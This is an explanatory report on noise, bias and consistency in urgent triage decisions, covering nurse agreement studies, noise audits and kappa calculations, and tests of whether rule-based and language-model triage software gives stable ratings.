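# Automated analysis and human judgement in urgent, high-stakes decisions: consistency, reliability and error

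## What is being compared, and in which decisions

A decision support system is software that analyses a case and gives a person information about it, an estimate of risk or a recommended action. Hospitals, ambulance services and armed forces use such systems, including for decisions that somebody has to make in seconds or minutes and that can lead to deaths. One of the main arguments for them is consistency. Competent people often judge the same urgent case differently, so what happens to a patient depends partly on who is on duty. A program that applies one method to every case ought to reduce that dependence, but even if it does, patients may not be better off.

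In this report, a decision is urgent and high-stakes if there is little time, errors have serious consequences, and the information is incomplete when the person has to decide. These features make one another worse. A doctor with only four minutes, for example, cannot order another test to fill a gap in the information. An emergency dispatcher has to choose an ambulance based on what a frightened relative says over the telephone. A military commander may have less than a minute to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. A decision about surgery for a slow-growing tumour can be just as grave and uncertain, but it leaves time for a second opinion. Time pressure is particularly important when software gives advice, because checking that advice also takes time.

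### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does it within minutes of the patient's arrival, before a doctor takes over. Time and information are scarcest at this point, and decisions vary a good deal, according to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians.

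Most American nurses sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share of US emergency departments that use it at 94%. The nurse works through four questions in order:

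1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? Any of these can make the patient level 2.
3. How many different kinds of resource (blood tests, a scan, an intravenous drug) will the patient need before the department can admit or discharge them? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.
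4. Are the vital signs of a patient at levels 3 to 5 outside the normal limits? For an adult the limits are a heart rate of 100, a breathing rate of 20 and an oxygen saturation of 92%. If they are, the nurse reconsiders whether the patient belongs higher up.

In an invented example, a triage nurse has a few minutes to assign a triage level to a woman of 58 whose chest has felt tight since breakfast. She feels sick, her pulse is 104 and her oxygen level is normal. She is talking and her blood pressure is stable, so she is not level 1. The Emergency Nurses Association places active chest pain at level 2 if it is suspicious for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart. The nurse has to judge whether it is. Indigestion can also make the chest feel tight, and a heart attack can cause nausea or weakness without the classic pain, which is one reason the association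 tells nurses to pay close attention to women.

Two nurses can follow the same procedure and reach different ratings. A nurse who suspects a heart problem stops at the second question and assigns level 2. A colleague who suspects indigestion goes on to the third question, expects the patient to need blood tests and an electrocardiogram, counts these as two resources and assigns level 3. The colleague must then reconsider that rating because the patient's pulse is 104, but does not have to change it.

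According to ACEP Now, patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor within minutes, while those at level 3, who make up 50 to 70% of all patients, face long waits and an uncertain course. If the woman is having a heart attack, level 3 is undertriage, a rating less urgent than her condition requires. Overtriage, a rating more urgent than her condition requires, would give her a bed and a doctor's attention that someone else in the waiting room needed more.

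### Noise, bias and consistency

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Bias is average error in one direction across many judgements. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case, whether or not the answer is right. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, illustrates the difference between noise and bias with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and a noisy team's shots scatter around it. The table below shows noise and bias in an invented triage example, in which four groups of five nurses rate the woman with chest pain and later tests show that level 2 was correct.

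| Group | Five ratings | Average | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | none | none |
| Consistent and wrong | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | one level too low in urgency | none |
| Scattered, right on average | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | none | three levels |
| Scattered, wrong on average | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | one level too low in urgency | three levels |

The consistent and wrong group has no noise at all, and every nurse in it undertriages the patient. The group that is right on average has no bias, yet four of its five nurses put her in the wrong place. An average of this kind is small comfort in an emergency department, since each patient meets one nurse, and overtriage of one patient does nothing for another whom a colleague has sent to wait. (ESI levels are also ranks rather than quantities, so averaging them is a simplification.)

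Now suppose nobody knows the correct level. The scatter in the last two groups is still visible, but the two consistent groups differ only in the number they agree on. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a target, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. A hospital can therefore measure noise without establishing who was right, but it could mistake agreement for accuracy. If nurses agree more since the software arrived, their scattered judgements could equally have become correct or uniformly wrong.

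Kahneman points out in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that noise can be seen only in a set of judgements, never in a single one. People use "bias" to mean prejudice or a habit of mind that leads to error. In remarks published by the bank UBS, Kahneman separates the mental mechanism from the average error, which is bias in the statistical sense. The two are often connected. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which Black patients in US veterans' hospitals received less urgent ESI levels than white patients. If the patients were equally ill, that difference is also statistical bias, whatever the nurses were thinking.

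### Why people differ

Two nurses can agree on every fact about a woman with chest pain and still have different thresholds for how suspicious a pain must be to count as high-risk. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, a 2026 study of a triage scale for ambulance crews, gives a clear example. In one written case, all 34 raters reached the same low-urgency level from the vital signs, but 16 then moved the patient up to a high-urgency level and 18 did not, because they disagreed about which listed warning sign applied.

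In *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale*, pairs of nurses with more than seven years of triage experience agreed more closely than pairs with less. However, the Emergency Nurses Association reports that more experienced nurses tend to undertriage and less experienced ones to overtriage. If both findings hold generally, more experienced nurses are more consistent but somewhat biased towards undertriage.

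Circumstances also affect triage ratings. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* points out that a first impression that a patient looks stable can act as an anchor and lead to a less urgent rating. Crowding can have a similar effect. The nurses' association complains that colleagues press triage nurses to downgrade patients when beds are short, although the number of free beds has no bearing on how ill a patient is.

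Fatigue and the order in which cases arrive may also explain some inconsistency in human judgement. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20% of those they saw last. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, cite that result and doubt that it generalises. They fixed their tests in advance, applied them to 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, and found no sign that tired nurses gave more urgent ratings or fell back on their usual answer. Fatigue could still have a weaker effect, or an effect only in certain settings.

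Some of these causes make one nurse consistently stricter than another, while others make the same nurse's ratings vary from one hour to the next. Some variation is correct rather than noise, as when a patient's condition changes between two ratings or a relative arrives with new information.

### Kinds of decision support system

Software can arrive at its output in several ways. The simplest is a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as one that prompts for an electrocardiogram whenever an adult reports chest pain. A statistical or machine-learning model calculates a risk from patterns in the records of past patients, and might put the woman's chance of needing intensive care at 4%. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text, can work directly from the nurse's notes and answers in free text.

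The line between AI and automation is not always clear. In *From 911 to Hospital*, a study of American ambulance crews, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) reserve "AI" for systems that learn from data and "automation" for those that follow a fixed procedure. They concede, however, that some products combine the two and that people used to call the older rule-based systems AI as well.

A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, and so does an ordinary statistical model once its developers have stopped adjusting it. Fatigue and the previous patient don't affect either one, and both apply the same threshold at every desk and on every shift. This is the reason to expect machines to vary less than people. It is weaker for an LLM, which may give different answers when run twice on the same notes.

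Even a perfectly repeatable program is only certain to give the same output if it is given the same input. If one nurse types "chest tightness, anxious" and another types "chest pain, clammy" for the same patient, the program receives two different cases. Much of what nurses rely on is never entered. In *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, Hvid, Arvig and colleagues (2026) observed triage in three Danish departments and found that staff relied on tacit knowledge that they do not routinely document. Using a single threshold everywhere can also lead to shared error, in which many decision makers make the same mistake because they rely on the same system and its threshold is wrong.

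How much of the decision the software takes over is separate from how it calculates. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each of which can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. A coarser division is enough for most purposes. A system informs if it shows the nurse an earlier electrocardiogram or a risk estimate, recommends if it displays "level 2", and acts if it moves the woman up the queue without waiting for the nurse.

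When time is short, there is less difference between software that recommends an action and software that takes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) does not treat software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. So a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and a few measurements can escape enforcement. But the same program stays under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, which is the kind of prediction a triage nurse needs.

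### Person alone, machine alone, and the two together

Automation bias is following a wrong machine recommendation, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, found both problems in experts and novices alike, and the FDA holds that urgency makes automation bias worse. People can also rely on a machine too little. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 article on nursing, describes a ward nurse who has had so many false alarms about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that she dismisses the next alarm by reflex.

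For this reason an evaluation needs to measure how well the person does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well the person does with the machine's output, ideally on the same patients. The first two results don't determine the third. Suppose a nurse alone rates 70 of 100 patients correctly, a program alone rates 80 correctly, and both are right about the same 60. Then only the nurse is right about 10 patients, only the program is right about 20, and both are wrong about 10. If the nurse now uses the program and always chooses one of the two ratings, the number of correct ratings depends on which of the program's recommendations the nurse overrides. It can be as high as 90, if the nurse chooses correctly at every disagreement where one rating is right, or as low as 60, if the nurse chooses wrongly each time, which is worse than either would have done alone.

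Consistency is no easier to predict. In the table, five nurses all rated the woman at level 3. If a program recommends level 2 every time, and three of them accept the advice while two do not, the ratings become 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The perfectly consistent program has then introduced noise into a group that had none, but it has also moved three of the five nurses to the right answer.

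## Measuring how far people differ on the same urgent case

To tell whether software has made its triage nurses more consistent, a hospital needs to know how much they differed before. It can't get this from its ordinary records, because two nurses who assign different triage levels have nearly always seen different patients. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein propose a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases separately. In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) recommend that cancer doctors, who often outline the same tumour differently, use a noise audit to get a baseline before they try to improve anything.

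### The noise audit, step by step

Kahneman ran an audit of this kind at an insurance company. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, an interview, he recalls giving a large number of underwriters the same highly realistic cases to price, and asking the executives what they expected the exercise to show. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a guide based on the appendix to the 2021 book, begins by setting up a team that includes experts in the subject. For emergency triage, the team's work could go as follows:

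1. Choose cases that look like the ones nurses meet at work, unclear ones included. Teaching cases are convenient, and Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, used 30 of them from the ESI handbook in four Swiss hospitals. But teaching cases are probably clearer than real patients, and some nurses may remember them from training.
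2. Give every nurse the same information and have each one rate the cases alone. If they talk first, the audit measures how well they persuade each other.
3. Impose the real time limit. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* reports that triage of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five. Nurses who get ten quiet minutes per case are doing a different job.
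4. Repeat some cases on another day in disguise, with a new name, a slightly different age and a different place in the order, but the same clinical facts. A nurse who recognises a case may simply repeat the earlier answer.
5. Separate the variation into its parts.

The last step needs some arithmetic. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, set out the judgements in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each case. The invented table below does the same for four nurses who rate the urgency of four patients from 0 to 100. (A scale of this kind avoids the problem that ESI levels are ranks.)

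| | Chest pain | Fever at age 80 | Abdominal pain | Twisted ankle | Nurse's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 84 | 58 | 64 | 18 | 56 |
| Nurse B | 68 | 74 | 48 | 34 | 56 |
| Nurse C | 72 | 46 | 36 | 22 | 44 |
| Nurse D | 56 | 62 | 52 | 6 | 44 |
| Average for the case | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

The differences along the bottom row are not noise, since chest pain should get a higher rating than a twisted ankle. Kejriwal and colleagues warn that a measure based on the spread of case averages would be well above zero even if the judges agreed perfectly.

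System noise, the total unwanted variation, is the spread within a column. The four ratings for chest pain are 14 above, 2 below, 2 above and 14 below their average of 70. The squares of these differences are 196, 4, 4 and 196, which average 100, and the square root of 100 is 10. The other three columns also give 10, so system noise is 10.

Level noise is the variation that arises because some judges are stricter than others across all cases. In the right-hand column, each nurse's average is 6 points from the overall average of 50, so level noise is 6.

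Pattern noise is variation because judges rank or weigh particular cases differently. Nurse A's ratings are 6 points above average overall, which would put her at 76 for the chest pain and 66 for the fever. She actually gives 84 and 58, so she is 8 points higher than her own level predicts on one patient and 8 points lower on the other. Every rating in the table is 8 points away from its prediction in this sense, and pattern noise is 8. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's formula connects the three quantities:

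system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Here that is 100 = 36 + 64. Because the parts add as squares, removing one reduces the total by less than the size of that part. If the hospital trained all four nurses to the same average strictness, level noise would fall from 6 to zero, but system noise would fall only from 10 to 8.

Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times, and in this formula it is part of pattern noise. Half the squared difference between a nurse's two ratings of a repeated case estimates the variance, which is occasion noise squared. If the two ratings are typically 7 points apart, the variance is 49 ÷ 2, or about 25, and occasion noise is about 5. That leaves about 39 of the 64 for stable pattern noise, the lasting differences in how the nurses see particular kinds of patient. Training might settle a lasting disagreement about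 elderly patients with fevers, but it is less likely to help a nurse whose own answer changes from week to week.

An audit done in a single sitting can also mistake a temporary effect for a lasting difference between people. A nurse who is exhausted that day and gives every patient a low rating will appear to have a permanently high threshold.

### Working out kappa

Most triage studies report something simpler than a full audit. They give kappa, a measure of agreement between judges beyond what chance would produce, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two nurses rate the same 100 patients, and all of the ratings fall at levels 2, 3 and 4:

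| | Nurse F: level 2 | Nurse F: level 3 | Nurse F: level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse E: level 2 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Nurse E: level 3 | 8 | 44 | 8 | 60 |
| Nurse E: level 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 44 + 12 = 68 patients, or 68%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each nurse assigns level 2 to 20% of patients, so if they assigned levels at random in these proportions, both would choose level 2 for 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2). Both would choose level 3 for 36% and level 4 for another 4%, which makes 44% in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

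kappa = (0.68 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.43

Both nurses use each level equally often, so neither is stricter than the other. All of their disagreement is pattern noise, which here includes any occasion noise.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. In the common quadratic version, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The nurses are one level apart on 32% of patients and never two levels apart, so their weighted disagreement is 0.32. By chance, they would be one level apart on 48% of patients and two levels apart on 8%, which gives 0.48 + (4 × 0.08) = 0.80. Weighted kappa is then 1 − (0.32 ÷ 0.80) = 0.60. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, cite a guideline that treats values below 0.60 as unacceptably low in healthcare. Weighted kappa just reaches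 that threshold, although unweighted kappa for the same 100 pairs of ratings falls below it.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which makes sense in principle because confusing levels 1 and 5 is worse than confusing levels 4 and 5. But it also counts the step from level 2 to level 3 as a near miss, and that step matters a great deal to the woman with chest pain. Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi (2015), in *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, had ten nurses in Saudi Arabia rate 160 cases on a five-level Canadian scale and found a high quadratically weighted kappa of 0.871. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that exact agreement was only 52% to 61% at each of the five levels.

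Unweighted kappa has a different weakness. It depends heavily on the mix of patients. If two nurses each assign level 3 to 90% of patients at random and level 2 to the rest, they will agree on 82% of patients, but their kappa will be zero. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the percentage of exact agreement and how often each level was assigned.

### How far triage nurses agree

*Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* describes an early study of the ESI in Boston, in which researchers and triage nurses assigned the same level to 77% of patients and were one level apart on 22%. *Emergency Severity index* (Mirhaghi, 2015) reports similar agreement for nurses, at 79% with a kappa of 0.54, and slightly lower agreement for physicians, at 71% with a kappa of 0.45. Experts agreed on 85% of cases, only six percentage points more than nurses,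 but their kappa was much higher, at 0.81. The extra agreement is unlikely to explain all of that difference. The experts may have rated a wider spread of cases, or the kappas may not all be of the same type.

Other studies report much closer agreement. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* gives an adapted kappa of 0.94 for nurses in a study of 240 cases. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, by Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), two experienced nurses rated 50 simulated patients and reached a weighted kappa of 0.842. However, an LLM wrote the nurse-patient conversations for those cases with access to the correct ESI level, so the patients may have sounded more like textbook examples of their level than real patients do.

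The triage levels at which nurses disagree matter as much as how often they disagree. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a meta-analysis of scales for children, suggests that most disagreement concerns levels 2 to 4, because patients at level 1 are plainly critically ill and those at level 5 are plainly stable. If so, an audit team can raise its agreement figures just by including more level 1 and level 5 cases, but it would then miss most of the disagreement that affects how long patients wait.

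Together, the studies that report exact agreement suggest that two nurses using the ESI disagree on roughly one patient in five, usually by one level. The kappas cannot be usefully ranked because they were calculated on different cases with different formulas.

### Five million visits

Agreement studies tend to be small, but *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covered 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020, by comparing triage levels with the care patients later received. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules for detecting wrong triage levels from electronic records. For example, a patient at level 3 who later needed a ventilator counted as undertriaged, and a patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged.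 Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the computer's classification agreed with it 96% of the time.

By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention, nurses had placed only 66% at level 1 or 2.

These rates measure error rather than noise, since each patient received only one rating. The rules also rely on hindsight. A nurse who suspects a heart problem and assigns level 2 has followed the scale correctly, but if the patient ends up using no resource other than an electrocardiogram, the rating counts as overtriage. The results apply to version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 has since replaced.

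Some of the findings point towards noise. The undertriage rate was three times as high in some hospitals as in others, and the overtriage rate two and a half times as high, although all 21 used the same scale. Hospitals see different patients, which could account for part of the gap. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Bias in one direction should raise one of these risks and lower the other. The increase in both suggests that nurses' ratings of Black patients were more scattered, and also more often too low.

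Whether a wrong triage level delays treatment depends on what the hospital does next. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) looked at 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions at the same hospitals, and estimated that nurses undertriaged 37% of them. Among patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, those who were undertriaged waited about 9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. Among patients with the type of heart attack that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram, the difference in time to that test was under a minute. The hospitals had a protocol under which nurses quickly arranged an electrocardiogram for anyone who might be having a heart attack, whatever their triage level. At such a hospital, our two nurses'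 disagreement over level 2 or level 3 would matter less to the woman with chest pain.

### Strict nurses and lenient nurses

Neither kappa nor an error rate shows whether two nurses disagree about how urgent a case is or only about how urgent it must be to justify an urgent response. Vicovaro and colleagues tried to separate the two among nurses who answer emergency calls in Venice. In their model, a nurse forms an impression of how urgent a call is, from 0 to 1, and sends an ambulance with its siren on if the impression is above the nurse's personal threshold. Two nurses who both put a call at 0.6 will make different decisions if one has a threshold of 0.3 and the other 0.7. But if one nurse puts a call at 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2, and another puts it at 0.7 with a threshold of 0.6, both will send an ambulance with its siren on even though they disagree widely about how urgent the call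 is.

Twenty-one nurses listened to the same 15 recordings of real calls, which lasted a minute and a half on average, and chose a priority code after each one. Two senior nurses had already rated the calls as reference experts, and the model sets their threshold at 0.5. The 21 nurses had an average threshold of 0.53, so as a group they had almost no bias relative to the experts. Three nurses had thresholds above 0.7, so they tended to undertriage, and one had a threshold below 0.3. Nurses with higher thresholds had also assigned more non-urgent codes in their real work in 2019 (a correlation of 0.58), so these differences were not an artefact of the test.

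One of the nurses with a high threshold had a kappa of only 0.35 with the experts, but 0.73 once the model had corrected for the threshold. This nurse assessed the calls much as the experts did and only needed to send ambulances with sirens more readily. Five others had thresholds close to the ideal but the lowest agreement with the experts, so they would need training on particular kinds of call. Such habits might persist partly because emergency staff very rarely find out what happened to their patients, according to the emergency physician Jeremiah Hinson, quoted in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* (Brooks, 2024).

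Even after the correction, the average kappa between pairs of nurses was only 0.47, compared with 0.61 between the nurses and the experts. The correction should have removed most level noise, so a good deal of pattern noise remained. The true disagreement may be larger, because the model used the experts' ratings as its starting estimate of every nurse's impressions, which pulls the nurses' corrected answers towards one another. The nurses also heard a colleague's questions and the caller's replies, whereas on a real call each would have asked their own questions and might have learned different things. However, this was a small group of volunteers at one centre, and each heard every recording only once, so some of what looks like pattern noise will be occasion noise.

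### The same person twice, and different teams

There is less evidence on occasion noise. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, screened 2,079 papers about doctors' decisions and found 14 relevant ones, only three of which showed occasion noise. In one of these, surgeons answered questions about the same 19 cases at different times. They reversed at least a fifth of their answers in 12 of the cases, and more than 40% in one case. The surgeons were answering a survey, with no patient present and no time pressure, so these figures may not apply to emergencies.

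Air traffic control comes closer to the urgent, high-stakes decisions this report covers. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014), Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator, and later replayed each controller's own solutions as if they were advice from an automated system. Controllers sometimes rejected them. This looks like occasion noise, since each controller had previously chosen the same solution for the same traffic. But they thought a machine was advising them, and some may have rejected the advice for that reason. Separating these explanations would require presenting the same replays as a colleague's suggestions, or having the controllers solve the problem again without advice.

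Teams make many urgent decisions, and they too can differ on the same case. Nuclear control-room crews train together and follow detailed written procedures, but in simulator exercises at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, crews differed in how quickly they diagnosed the same simulated emergency and in the route they took through the procedures. Discussion may well reduce differences within a crew, but it doesn't bring that crew into line with others that haven't heard it. In an audit of team decisions, the judge in each row of the table should therefore be a whole crew.

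### What time pressure adds

Nearly all of these studies tested people in calmer settings than the ones they work in. The Venice nurses, for example, took the test before or after a shift. If time pressure makes people less consistent, the studies understate the noise in real emergencies.

There is experimental evidence that time pressure makes people's judgements less consistent. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Judgment in Multiple Cue Probability Learning* (1986), Rothstein had people learn to predict a number from several cues and then make predictions with or without time pressure. Those under pressure still gave the cues roughly the right importance, but they applied what they had learned less consistently from one case to the next, which is occasion noise in the terms of the noise audit. The task was an abstract laboratory exercise, very different from triage, and professionals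 with years of experience working under time pressure may be less affected.

A study of emergency services seems to show the opposite. Fradera (2015), in *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, describes a two-day exercise in Britain in which nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies responded to an imaginary plane crash over a city. When a problem needed more than two agencies, they were more likely to deal with it successfully if they felt short of time. Without that pressure, staff kept gathering information within their own agency instead of coordinating with the others. The researchers' explanation is that people put off hard choices because they expect to regret them.

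The two results are compatible because the two groups could fail in different ways. Rothstein's participants had to answer every time, so only the quality of their answers could suffer. The agencies could also fail by not deciding, and a deadline made that less likely. Setting a goal also helped. The handover from the emergency services to the local authority had no deadline, but the strategy team had made it an explicit goal, and the agencies communicated well about it.

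The exercise can't show whether pressure made the agencies more consistent. It looked at six problems in one imaginary disaster, and nobody repeated it with other teams. The urgent problems may also have been easier to coordinate for reasons unrelated to urgency. Fradera adds that pressure leads experts to match a situation to patterns they know. Those patterns come from each person's experience, so two commanders could both decide faster under pressure and still decide differently.

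Rothstein's experiment seems the closer comparison for a triage nurse, who has to assign a level to every patient within minutes. The air-crash exercise is more relevant to a commander who can wait for one more report. In either case, a noise audit could measure the effect of time pressure directly by having the same people judge equivalent cases, half under the real time limit and half without one.

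### When disagreement is not noise

Noise is defined as unwanted variation, so someone has to decide which variation is unwanted. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), a study of how scientists rate published research, points out that disagreement does not in itself mean a system has failed, and that what looks like noise at one level of analysis may be systematic at another.

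The experts rated one of the Venice calls at an average of 5 out of 10 for urgency, where anything above 5 called for a siren. Only 29% of the nurses agreed with the resulting decision not to use one. It would be odd to call the other 71% wrong, since the experts had placed the call right at the boundary. In another recording, the patient was a woman of 82 with a history of heart disease, an irregular heartbeat and pain. The experts rated her at 8, but a third of the nurses would have sent an ambulance without a siren. Vicovaro and colleagues suspect that her clear, loud voice reassured them. This disagreement is much more likely to be noise, since a strong voice is weak evidence that an elderly heart patient is safe.

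Disagreement can also be legitimate when people face different decisions. A dispatcher with one free ambulance may hold it back for a worse call, while a colleague in the next district with six free ambulances sends one at once. An audit that leaves out the number of free ambulances would record this as noise. Sometimes people agree on all the facts but disagree about values, such as how much risk to one patient is acceptable for the sake of another.

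An audit team can deal with much of this by writing down which answers it would accept before anyone rates a case, and then counting only the variation that falls outside them. A hospital that decides this after seeing its results will be tempted to call most of the disagreement legitimate. Variation within the accepted range can still affect patients. If levels 2 and 3 are both defensible for a patient, a nurse who assigns either has made no mistake, but how long the patient waits still depends on which nurse was at the desk.

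## Testing whether the machine gives the same answer twice

A hospital that has audited its nurses can audit its software in much the same way. Software is easier to audit because a program that starts afresh each time can't recognise a repeated case, and fifty ratings of one patient cost very little. Five tests cover the main ways an answer might change when it should not.

| Test | What the tester changes | What a failure means |
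|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | The rating depends partly on chance |
| Rewording | The phrasing, but none of the facts | The rating depends on who typed the notes |
| Irrelevant detail | One fact that should not affect urgency | The system gives weight to something it should ignore |
| Model switch | The model, or its version | The rating depends on what the hospital bought, or on last night's update |
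| Site change | The hospital that the records come from | Results from one hospital do not carry over to another |

The site-change test can't use the same patients, because a patient can't be at two hospitals at once. The tester has to compare how well the ratings at each hospital match what later happened to its patients.

### How a fixed program can fail

Suppose a simple program adds up points and recommends level 2 for any patient with 10 or more. The woman with chest pain gets 3 points for her age, 3 for her pulse and 4 because the nurse typed "chest pain". Her total is 10, so the program will recommend level 2 every time the hospital reruns the case.

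This program passes the rerun test but fails the other four. If the nurse types "chest tightness", which scores only 3 points, the woman's total is 9 and she drops to level 3. A note that she often visits the department might take off a point, because frequent visitors in the program's training records were rarely seriously ill. The developer might raise the threshold to 11 in the next version. At another hospital, the nurses might write "CP", which the program does not recognise, leaving her with 6 points.

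### Why a language model can fail a rerun

An LLM produces its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely piece.

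Suppose a model gives the woman a 55% probability of level 2, 40% of level 3 and 5% of level 4. At temperature 1, two runs will agree only 47% of the time (0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05²). At temperature 0, the answer is level 2 every time, which looks reliable but hides how close the decision was. A slight change of wording could shift the probabilities to 46% for level 2 and 49% for level 3, and every run would then give level 3. A hospital that sets the temperature to 0 therefore removes most of the variation between identical runs but is still exposed to changes caused by rewording.

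A model can give different verdicts on the same question even at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of runs differed from the model's most common verdict. At temperature 0, 2.8% did for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to tiny rounding differences and to the way the provider's computers process requests in batches.

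The average combines two very different groups of questions. On about half the questions, under 3% of runs went against the model's usual verdict, while on the rest nearly 24% did. It took 11 runs on average to find a model's usual verdict with 95% reliability, but for the less stable half of the questions even 50 runs were too few. These were small, older models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the percentages may not apply to triage. But the patients who most need a consistent rating are also borderline cases.

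### Agreeing with itself and agreeing with another model

A flip rate of 13.6% means a single run matched the model's usual verdict about 86% of the time. The two models' usual verdicts matched each other on only 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51.

The 86% reflects occasion noise, the chance variation within one model. The 76% comes from comparing the verdicts each model reached over 50 runs, which average out most of that chance. It therefore mainly reflects lasting disagreement, the equivalent of level noise and stable pattern noise among nurses. A hospital can reduce occasion noise by running a case several times and taking the majority answer, but this won't make different models agree. Both models came from the same company, and models from different companies may differ more.

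The largest comparison in triage suggests that they differ a good deal. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the same instructions and the records of the same 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Twenty-five emergency physicians there had assigned the patients ESI levels. The table compares each model's ratings with the physicians'.

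| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average difference, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 more urgent |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 more urgent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 more urgent |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 more urgent |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 more urgent |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 more urgent |
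| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 more urgent |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same weighted kappa, but DeepSeek matched the physicians' rating exactly for 16 more patients in every hundred. GPT-5 Instant has the smallest average difference from the physicians but the lowest kappa, so its ratings must have been higher than theirs for some patients and lower for others, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

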